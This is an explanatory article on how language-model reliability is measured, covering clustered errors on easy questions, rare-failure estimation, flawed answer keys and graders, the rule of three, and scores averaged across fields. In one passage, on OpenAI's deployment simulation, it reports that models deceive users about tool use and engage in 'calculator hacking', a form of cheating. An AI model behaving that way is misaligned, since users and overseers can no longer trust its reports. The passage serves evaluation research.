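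DeepMind tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on family pass@4, which credits a model for solving a family at least once. They averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires consistent success. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, with 92.4%. Faisal reports 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, the model that led AA-Omniscience. The weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%, although it solved nearly 99% of families at least once.

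### How many right answers a family needs

A score of 92.4% is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers in a row must be right. A model that is right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get four in a row right 92% of the time but 16 in a row only 72% of the time.

Faisal reports that a family counts only if the model is correct on all 16 attempts, four at each of the family's four prompts. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish news summary, also refers to 16 correct answers in a row. The published scores rule out the main alternative rule, that a model needs just one right answer to each of the four prompts. Under that rule, a model with 4% of its answers wrong could fail at most about 16% of families, because each wrong answer can make only one family fail. Gemini 4 Carbon was among the top five, so at most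 about 4% of its answers were wrong, but it failed 19.5% of families.

DeepMind sampled each prompt six times, which is enough to estimate the chance that four attempts would all succeed. If a model gets five of the six right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts are all correct, so the usual estimate of that chance is one third for that prompt.

Scores on family pass^4, which requires all 16 answers in a family to be right, are much higher than independent errors would produce. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right. If its errors were independent, it would score only 70% on family pass^4, but it scored 92.4%. The lowest score among the top five, 80.5%, is also above the 72% that a 98% accurate model with independent errors would get.

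The errors are therefore concentrated in a few families. Astra's results would fit a model that got 29% of answers wrong in about ten families and made no errors in the other 126. Astra solved every family at least once, so its failures aren't purely systematic. It most resembles the third model in the table above, which answers a few questions inconsistently and the rest reliably.

The claim in Faisal's summary that even the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time" is misleading. Astra got at least one question wrong in 7.6% of families, but only 2.2% of its answers were wrong.

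### Why the exam doesn't estimate everyday failure rates

Neither figure measures how often Astra fails on easy questions in general, because DeepMind kept only seeds that at least one model had already got wrong. The five screening models made 20 attempts in total at each candidate seed. If every model had a 2% chance of failing a question on each attempt, the question would have a 33% chance of producing at least one error. If the chance of failing were 0.1%, it would have only a 2% chance. The screening was therefore about 17 times as likely to select the more error-prone question, and reviewers then selected for failures that looked absurd.

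This was a sensible choice for a test meant to find weaknesses, since a random sample of easy questions would have produced very few errors. But it means the scores probably overstate how often the models fail on ordinary easy questions, perhaps by a lot. The choice of screening models may also affect the ranking, since two came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If related models share weaknesses, the exam may contain more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude than for GPT, which could explain some of the OpenAI models' lead.

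People also made mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores. If a person with 90.8% accuracy made errors at random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster as well, so the real rate could differ, but many people might not get a perfect score on family pass^4 without checking their work.

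The exam has only 136 families, so a rough calculation puts the margin of error on Astra's 92.4% at four or five points either way. Differences of a few points between models may be due to chance.

### Failures that survive voting

An exam with six attempts per prompt can show that errors cluster, but it can't show which inputs cause very rare failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied this problem in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) using school arithmetic, for which a computer can generate as many questions as needed and calculate the answers.

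They turned nine word problems into templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers. One includes the line "Jamie is juggling at a circus" and gives the fraction of the balls that are golf balls and the fraction of the golf balls that are blue. The task is to find the number of blue golf balls. Filling in the blanks produced roughly 100,000 versions of each problem. The team tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b set to low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They counted a failure when the majority answer from several attempts was wrong or the vote was tied.

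The failures were often spread unevenly, with a single value of a number accounting for most of them.

| Model | Problem | Value | Share of failures with that value | Share if failures were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Sugar and water in a ratio | 1 cup of water in the ratio | 86% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (low effort) | Juggling balls | 2/7 of the golf balls are blue | 82% | 3% |
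| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 35 units of land | 81% | 11% |

Changing the names, drinks and places in a question made almost no difference, but changing the numbers did. In one question, half of 168 balls were golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. gpt-oss-20b correctly found that there were 84 golf balls, but then gave 84 × 2/7 as 12, which is one seventh of 84, instead of 24. It handled other fractions well.

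The fraction 2/7 caused failures only in certain combinations, such as with 84. There are 31 possible fractions, and the model's overall failure rate on this problem was between 0.03% and 0.05% with the larger votes. If 82% of those failures involved 2/7, then only about 1% of the questions with that fraction produced a wrong majority answer, which is more than 100 times the average rate for the other fractions.

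Larger votes made the failures more concentrated, because they removed random errors and left the systematic ones. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failure rate on the fruit problem fell by 85%, from 0.87% with four attempts per vote to 0.127% with eight. Part of that fall may come from having fewer ties. Doubling the vote again, to 16 attempts, reduced the rate by only another quarter, to 0.095%.

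Kim and colleagues measure how concentrated the failures are by comparing how often each value appears among them with an even spread. They add up the absolute differences and halve the total, which gives 0 for an even spread and 1 − 1/*n* if all the failures fall on one of *n* values. In the fruit problem, the amount of land has nine possible values and the number of fruits per unit has 60, so the maximum scores are 0.889 and 0.983. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reached both with the largest vote. Practically all its remaining failures therefore involved a single multiplication, which the paper's examples show to be 35 × 43. One version in 540 contains that product. Given the overall failure rate, the model must have got about half of those versions wrong even after voting.

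### Small differences above 99.9%

On a problem about fish, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate when each answer was decided by a vote over 16 attempts, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them. But their failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. Per million questions, gpt-oss-20b would fail on 254, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 328 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 614.

In the failure rates for votes of 16, the models' ranking changed from problem to problem, so gpt-oss-20b isn't necessarily the most reliable model at arithmetic. "None seen" means the team found no failures among about 100,000 versions, in some cases with a vote smaller than 16.

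| Problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | gpt-oss-20b (low effort) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of remoras attached to a fish | 0.061% | 0.025% | 0.033% |
| Chances when rolling a die | 7.2% | 2.6% | 0.34% |
| Popcorn popping at changing rates | 4.5% | 0.37% | 2.6% |
| Fruit harvest | 0.31% | none seen | 0.095% |
| Objects left over after filling trays | none seen | 0.16% | none seen |

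The last problem needs only a multiplication and a subtraction, and gpt-oss-20b was the only one of the three models to fail on it. The other two did not share its weaknesses, which nobody could have predicted from how hard the problem is for a person.

These failure rates are for answers chosen by a vote over several attempts, whereas a chatbot's user normally gets a single attempt. The rate for one attempt is probably higher on most of these problems, since voting filters out random errors.

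### How the estimator works

Rare failures are expensive to count. To estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a typical sampling error of one in a million, a tester who picks questions at random needs about ten million of them. Kim and colleagues reduce that number by looking mainly where failures are likely and then correcting for having done so:

1. Pick a batch of questions at random, with every value of every blank equally likely. Run the model and note the failures.
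2. Look at which values appear in the failures, and make those values somewhat more likely in the next batch. The team moved a tenth of the way towards the pattern of the failures each time.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds. The questions gradually concentrate on the values that cause trouble. This is the cross-entropy method, which engineers also use to estimate the chance of rare accidents.
4. Mix in some questions picked evenly, between 10% and 50% of the total, so that no part of the range goes unexamined.
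5. Give each failure a weight equal to its question's probability under even sampling divided by its probability under the new sampling. Add up the weights and divide by the number of questions.

The weights stop the deliberate search for failures from inflating the estimate. Suppose that even sampling picks the fraction 2/7 once in 31 questions, that the adjusted sampling picks it half the time, and that the model fails 1% of questions containing 2/7. In 1,000 adjusted questions, about 500 contain 2/7, and the model fails five of these. Each failure has a weight of (1/31) ÷ (1/2), or about 0.065, so together they count as 0.32 failures in 1,000, or 0.032%, which is the correct contribution of 2/7 to the overall failure rate. In 1,000 evenly sampled questions, only about 32 would contain 2/7, and there is a nearly three-in-four chance that the model would answer them all correctly, leading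 a tester to conclude that there was no problem.

The biggest reduction in questions was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the fruit problem, where uniform sampling needed 156 times as many questions to reach an equally narrow margin of error. This is expected because nearly all the failures came from one multiplication, which uniform sampling reaches once in 540 questions. With four attempts per vote, uniform sampling needed only 1.06 times as many questions on the same problem, because random errors were still scattered over many inputs.

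The 156-fold saving was by far the largest. The next best combination gave a 17-fold saving, and many gave between two- and eightfold. On the popcorn problem, where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed on 2.6% of questions and the failures were spread more widely, the method saved nothing with votes of 16. The method works best when failures are rare and concentrated, and the researchers warn that it may do worse without voting.

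The researchers couldn't afford to test large models, so it remains uncertain whether the failures of leading models are as concentrated as those of the smaller ones. Humanity's First Exam suggests that they cluster to some degree, but its question families are too few and varied to isolate a single input value. School arithmetic also suits the method unusually well because every question has a short list of blanks and one correct answer, so a program can vary the blanks and grade the results. Requests to a chatbot have no such list. A tester could build templates for dosage calculations or tax questions, but would find only the failures caused by the parts of the template that vary.

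When the method finds a troublesome value, the developer can train the model on more examples of it or add a safeguard. This makes systematic failures in a narrow task more manageable than one might expect, given that they persist under voting.

### Answers that change from day to day

People use chatbots over weeks, and in that time both the chatbot and its answers may change. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tracked several leading chatbots over ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Its staff asked the same 22 questions every day and judged the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Among other things, the staff checked whether the facts were right and current, and whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when the question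 was worded differently.

Full Fact found that many of the answers were reliable, and that none of the models repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But "in a handful of cases" the models were clearly inconsistent, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

If a model answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, the difference may be due to random sampling, but the company may also have updated the model, or a search tool may have found a different page. Asking the question ten times within a few minutes would help to separate these explanations, since little besides the sampling would have time to change. The cause matters less to users, since someone who asked only on Sunday got the wrong answer either way.

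Other errors in the study look more systematic. Some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current. Several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Asking again is unlikely to help much if the model tends to ignore these differences. The study is too small to give a general failure rate, but it shows that both kinds of error occur in products the public uses, on subjects that affect people's rights.

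### Why models fail on easy questions

Sampling, described in the first section, explains how a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Sampling alone doesn't explain why this happens on some easy questions and hardly ever on others. It happens on the questions where the model already gives a wrong answer a substantial probability.

In one of the fish problems, sampling and a particular weakness combined to produce errors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had to express 319 feet as a percentage of 1,276 feet, which is exactly 25%. It set up the calculation correctly, but its first five attempts gave 24.75, 25, 25, 24.7 and 24.73. The model often approximated the division when it didn't need to, and chance determined whether the approximation was correct.

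Lowering the temperature to zero wouldn't make a model completely reliable. Roughly speaking, the model would always correctly answer the questions it usually gets right, but it would also fail every time on those it usually gets wrong.

Some errors with letters, such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", happen because software splits text into tokens. The same problem could arise in Humanity's First Exam, which includes tasks that need strict handling of symbols. It may also contribute to errors on the neon sign question, since a model that reads the sign as whole words still has to work out the third letter of each. But the exam's results don't separate errors caused by tokens from other mistakes with symbols, so it is unclear how much tokens contribute.

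Learned shortcuts seem to explain the sugar and water failures. In one version, Katy mixes teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in the ratio 15 to 1 and uses 736 teaspoons and cups in total. The right answer is 15/16 of 736, or 690 teaspoons. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct answered 360, writing that one cup equals 16 teaspoons in standard US measurements. Converting units helps in most recipe problems, but this one doesn't require it, and the conversion is also wrong because a US cup holds 48 teaspoons. The phrase "1 cup" probably triggers the conversion because it resembles the start of a conversion table.

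Some systematic failures lack such a clear explanation. Kim and colleagues found that models multiplied incorrectly, made copying mistakes and misread problems, but they didn't trace the models' internal calculations. Nobody has explained why gpt-oss-20b had trouble with 2/7 of 84 when it could handle other fractions.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam to weak visual perception, by far the largest cause. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of all wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Vision errors are common partly because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include images, but an image prompt was still at least about twice as likely as a text prompt to get a wrong answer. A person who only types questions to a chatbot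 would avoid most of these failures.

According to Kelly and colleagues, extra reasoning helps far less with these visual errors than with errors in text and symbols. A model can count a word's letters by spelling it out, and it may notice a slip in a multiplication if it writes out the steps. But if it has misread a picture, more reasoning may just build on the mistake. For a photograph of mugs, examining the image more closely would probably help more than reasoning for longer.

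Some of the arithmetic errors might disappear with more reasoning. Kim and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low effort, which keeps its chain of thought short. In the juggling example, the model went straight from 84 × 2/7 to 12. It might well have reached the correct answer, 24, if it had divided 84 by 7 and then doubled the result in separate written steps.

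## How much testing a low failure rate needs

A developer who has removed nearly all of a model's failures, both random and systematic, still has to show this to other people, and that gets harder as the model improves. A tester who sees no failures can't tell whether the model never fails or fails once in 100,000 answers.

### The rule of three

If a model fails on each request with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this is close to *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A model with a failure rate above 3/*n* would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing all *n* tests. So passing them all establishes, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

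This is the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If the tester sees even one failure, more tests are needed.

| Reliability to show | Highest failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 |
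| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 470,000 |

A model that only just meets the target will usually fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 requests without a failure. If its true failure rate is ten times lower, the chance is 74%. A perfect model would always pass, but the result would support only a claim of 1 in 100,000.

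Ordinary benchmarks are far too small to establish a very low failure rate. The current AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, so a perfect score would support a failure rate below 0.1%. For the 544 prompts of Humanity's First Exam, the figure is about 0.55%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Asking 3,000 questions 100 times each gives 300,000 answers but not 300,000 independent tests. It would expose random failures on those questions but miss any systematic failure on other questions.

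Small tests also make it hard to improve a model that is already good. Suppose a change to the training halves the failure rate, from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. On a 3,000-question benchmark, there is a 91% chance that both versions get everything right. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the developer would have to test each version on about 2.4 million requests. (Sampling aimed at failure-prone inputs can reduce such numbers where failures cluster.)

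### Errors in the answer key

A larger test doesn't help if its answer key is wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 20 of the answers in its key are wrong. A flawless model will score 98%. A model that scores 100% must have given 20 wrong answers, perhaps because it saw the key in its training text. A model that scores 98% could have made between 0 and 40 real errors, since it might match all 20 wrong entries and miss 20 other questions. A tester who doesn't know which entries are wrong can't tell from these scores which model is better.

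Vendrow et al. (2025) found in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that this problem was common. They sampled questions from fifteen older benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, common sense, images, and reading tables and text. Many researchers regarded these benchmarks as "saturated", meaning that models scored so high that the remaining errors were probably caused by flaws in the tests. They gave each sampled question to several language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong.

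One question in SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, describes 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key gave 2. The researchers corrected wrong answers like this one and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or impossible to answer. They removed 662 of the 3,662 questions, more than half of them from the image test, and corrected 26 answers in the other fourteen tests. These counts are lower limits, because the method misses any flawed question for which every model gave the key's answer.

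They call the cleaned tests "platinum benchmarks", on which a model should be able to score 100%. They then counted the errors of 24 models before and after cleaning. On eight of the fourteen text tests, flaws in the test caused most of the apparent errors.

| Test | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Share of errors caused by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
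| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU (high-school mathematics) | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

The rest were real errors that had been wrongly blamed on the tests. Vendrow and colleagues argue that developers had little reason to fix these errors, because researchers tend to abandon a benchmark once scores reach 90% to 95%.

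Some of the remaining failures were systematic. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because a school can't hire a fraction of a bus, although 737 is already a whole number. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

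The best model, OpenAI's o1 at high reasoning effort, made 23 errors on the 3,000 cleaned questions and none on ten of the fifteen tests. Cleaning removed mistakes that had limited how low a failure rate the tests could measure, but the largest of those ten had only 273 questions, so a perfect score on it supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.1%.

Those models date from early 2025 or before, but flawed answer keys are still a problem. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of the others. Land notes that people often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy their errors. One leading reward model (a model that scores answers during training) agreed with 78% of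 the wrong labels Land detected, while similar models agreed with 38%, as one would expect if the first model had learned the test's mistakes.

### Errors in grading

A test can also mark a right answer wrong even when its answer key is correct. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

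The auditors classified 308 apparent failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or keys, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. These shares don't apply to failures in general. On four of the six benchmarks, the auditors examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and a wrong key makes a correct answer fail every time.

The effect on scores was still very large. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. The auditors worked out their own solutions to 56 of them, and the model scored 82.6% on those before they changed any of the questions. The choice of problems can't explain this difference, because even if those 56 included every problem the model had answered correctly, its published score would rise to only about 40%. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences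 in evaluation.

The corrected scores may be somewhat too high because, on the same four benchmarks, nobody looked for wrong answers that the test had marked right, and the researchers dropped flawed questions instead of repairing them. Real failures also remained. On 45 of the 462 questions left across the six benchmarks, the model gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. On one question, it found the right three numbers (48, 16 and 128) every time but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves.

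For a test of very high reliability, grading may cost more than running the model. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of right answers would produce about 3,000 false alarms in 300,000 tests, and somebody would have to check them all. Grading every answer by hand, at one a minute, would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

A grader that accepts wrong answers does more damage than one that raises false alarms, because testers can recheck false alarms, while missed failures make a clean result weaker evidence of reliability. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*, and a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs 600,000 tests. For the same reason, the medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* lists how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects among the things to check when it reports none.

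### From a clean test to real use

Even a perfectly graded test supports a claim only about requests like those in the test. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines reliability relative to an "operational profile", which gives the probability that each task comes up in actual use. If tax questions make up 1% of the profile, a test of 300,000 requests with no failures includes only about 3,000 tax questions, which supports a claim that the failure rate on tax questions is below 1 in 1,000. The definition also assumes that tasks are independent, so it leaves out long conversations and agents, where an early mistake can cause later ones.

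OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT users' conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use, before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in real use.

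Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and a real rate of 35.2. This error came mainly from differences between the simulated software around the model and the real product, not from the requests. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. On the measure chosen in advance, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they did better for most behaviours whose rates changed a lot.

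The method also has a detection limit, which Williams and colleagues set at about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three gives the same figure for 100,000 tests with no failures. And the method doesn't solve the grading problem for factual errors, since a grader has to know the right answer to recognise a wrong one.

A test without failures also applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failures. A developer who updates an assistant every month would have to repeat the 300,000 tests each time, or argue that the update couldn't have affected the answers. It is hard to argue this because the model's weights are shared between all subjects.

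### The argument from aircraft software

Engineers faced a more extreme form of this problem when computers began controlling aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Observing a single failure would typically take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

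They also examined the shortcut of removing faults one by one and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by estimating future reliability from a record without failures. For an observer with no other information, a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failure has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failure. It therefore has only an even chance of lasting as long again. The same reasoning applies to numbers of answers. After 300,000 correct answers, there is about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 300,000, and about a 77% chance of at least one in the next million. This is consistent with the rule of three, which still allows a failure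 rate of 1 in 300,000.

They also saw diminishing returns from repairs. In tests of a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. The most frequent failures tend to appear first, as with the long tail of rare requests.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots, but the targets are usually much lower, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, in which a system gets only one input a day in use but testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. The testers could then show the one-in-a-billion figure in about 1.3 years. A chatbot developer could therefore easily collect 300,000 answers, and might manage a billion if nobody had to mark them. Butler and Finelli noted that judging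 whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it, and this seems to be the main obstacle for language models.

In other respects, language models are worse off than aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini list other grounds for confidence in a system, including simple design, small changes to a trusted predecessor, and mathematical proof, but they thought even these gave only limited help with software. A language model has billions of weights, a new version may behave differently in many places at once, and nobody can write a formal specification of the right answer to every question.

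Long use can supply the missing evidence, as it did for American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But this evidence comes only after release and depends on people noticing failures. Unlike a dead telephone line, a false date in a fluent answer may go unnoticed for years.

### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

Jones and colleagues argue that rare failures often give some warning, which could save testers much of this work. Their method relies on a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model might reply safely to all 1,000 queries in a test even though one of them had a 1% chance of producing a bad reply. An ordinary test would record 1,000 passes and miss that 1% chance.

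The method estimates this probability for each query and tracks how the highest one grows with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10^−4), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 100 (10^−2). The exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 10, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 3. In practice, the researchers calculate −log(−log *p*) for the ten riskiest queries, fit a straight line against the logarithm of the share of queries at least that risky, and extend the line.

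They tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about seeking power. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

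These forecasts are useful warnings, but they are too imprecise to establish that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. They covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, relied on only ten data points, and assumed that future queries would resemble the test queries. For factual errors, the tester would also need the right answer to every question and many sampled replies to each.

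The forecast can be badly wrong if a rare kind of request is missing from the sample. In the arithmetic study described earlier, nearly all of one model's remaining failures involved 35 × 43, and its behaviour on other multiplications would have given little warning of them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and proposes training the model itself so that its highest risks in a small sample predict those in a large one.

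Another approach splits a rare event into more common steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those produces a very long reply, and one in ten of those produces an endless one, the probability of an endless reply is 1 in 1,000. A tester can estimate the probability of each step from a modest sample by trying prompts similar to those that reached the previous step. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often twelve models produce excessively long replies, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. But the method needs failures that can be measured by degree, which is easier for a reply's length than for a wrong date. Eshra and colleagues also warn against treating their results as failure rates in real use, because their prompts were artificial strings of tokens.

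## What an average score hides

An overall score averages a model's results across all the questions in a test. Someone who asks only one kind of question may see a very different error rate, and a longer test with the same mix of questions won't show this.

### The test-maker's weights

A slice is a subset of test questions scored separately, such as one field, one language or one type of task. If a test has *n* slices with accuracies *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the overall accuracy is

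average = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

where the weights *w* add up to 1. If every question counts once, a slice's weight is its share of the questions. Some test-makers average the slice scores instead, so that a language with 50 questions counts as much as one with 5,000.

The test-maker chooses the weights behind an average score. Artificial Analysis weights knowledge work, coding, science and a "general" category at a quarter each in its Intelligence Index. The index is primarily in English, so other languages have a weight close to zero. That may be sensible for a general index, but a nurse in Nairobi would choose very different weights.

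Suppose a test covers 20 equally weighted fields. Model A scores 98% in 19 of them and 60% in law, for an average of 96.1%. Model B scores 95% in every field. Model A leads the table, but a lawyer gets a wrong answer 40% of the time with A and 5% of the time with B, which is eight times as many errors. (For simplicity, neither model abstains.)

| Share of a user's questions about law | Wrong answers with model A | Wrong answers with model B |
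|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% (the test's weight) | 3.9% | 5% |
| 8% | about 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 21% | 5% |
| 100% | 40% | 5% |

Model A is the better choice for people who ask about law in less than about 8% of their questions, and Model B is better for everyone else.

The average puts only a loose limit on how bad a slice can be. A slice's error rate can be as high as the overall error rate divided by the slice's weight. For model A, that is 3.9% divided by 0.05, or 78%, so its law score could have been as low as 22% with the same average. If the 42 topics of AA-Omniscience were all the same size, a model could get every question wrong on eight of them and still reach Claude Fable 5.2's overall accuracy of 79%, though that is very unlikely.

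### AA-Omniscience by field

AA-Omniscience divides its questions into six domains, and at its launch in November 2025 no model led in all of them. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 was best in business, and Grok 4 was best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

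They conclude that people should choose a model by its performance in their own field rather than its overall rank. But the three domain leaders were also the top three models overall, so the overall table would have given a good shortlist.

On the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three overall places, at different effort settings. Artificial Analysis also publishes a chart of scores by domain, coloured from red for the lowest score in each domain to green for the highest. The colours compare models within a domain, so a model could be green in law and still get many legal questions wrong if the other models did worse.

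Other tests also rank models differently by subject. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. On CaseLaw v2, a test of questions about court decisions, the same model scored 62%, the lowest of the top 15, while GPT-5.1 led with 73%.

A score for one part of a benchmark can also mislead if the model has seen the questions before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording benchmark questions reduced accuracy most in law and ethics, by 19.8 percentage points each. The law score on the original questions would therefore have misled readers more than the scores for most other subjects.

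### How precise a slice score is

Splitting a test into slices leaves fewer questions in each. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The original AA-Omniscience had about 143 questions per topic. For a score near 50%, that gives a margin of about 8 points either way.

| Questions scored | Number | Margin near 50% accuracy |
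|---|---|---|
| Original test, all questions | 6,000 | 1.3 points |
| Original test, one domain | about 1,000 | 3 points |
| Original test, one topic | about 143 | 8 points |
| Version 1.1, all questions | 3,000 | 1.8 points |
| Version 1.1, one topic | about 71 | 12 points |
| Original public sample, one topic | about 14 | 26 points |

Artificial Analysis released a public sample of 600 questions. Jackson and colleagues warn that it is too small to give reliable results by domain or topic.

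The domain rankings use the net score, which has twice the range of accuracy, so its margins of error can be twice as wide. For a domain of 1,000 questions, the margin is up to about 6 points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, though, because all models answer the same questions.

Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found that the overall score barely changed. But repeating the same questions doesn't reduce a topic's margin of error, which measures how much the score might vary with a different set of 143 questions on that topic.

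### Variation inside a field

The score for a single field is also an average, covering many specialties in medicine or many jurisdictions in law. For software engineering, Artificial Analysis breaks the AA-Omniscience score down by programming language. According to Aigazine's *AA-Omniscience Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56 in Python and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 34, but Gemini led in JavaScript by 56 to 50. If each language had about 143 questions, the difference in Python would probably be real, but the one in JavaScript could well be due to chance.

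The date of a fact also matters. Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions concerned facts first published in 2025, the year the test came out. So an accountant who mostly asks about this year's tax rules can learn little from the score about how well the model will answer.

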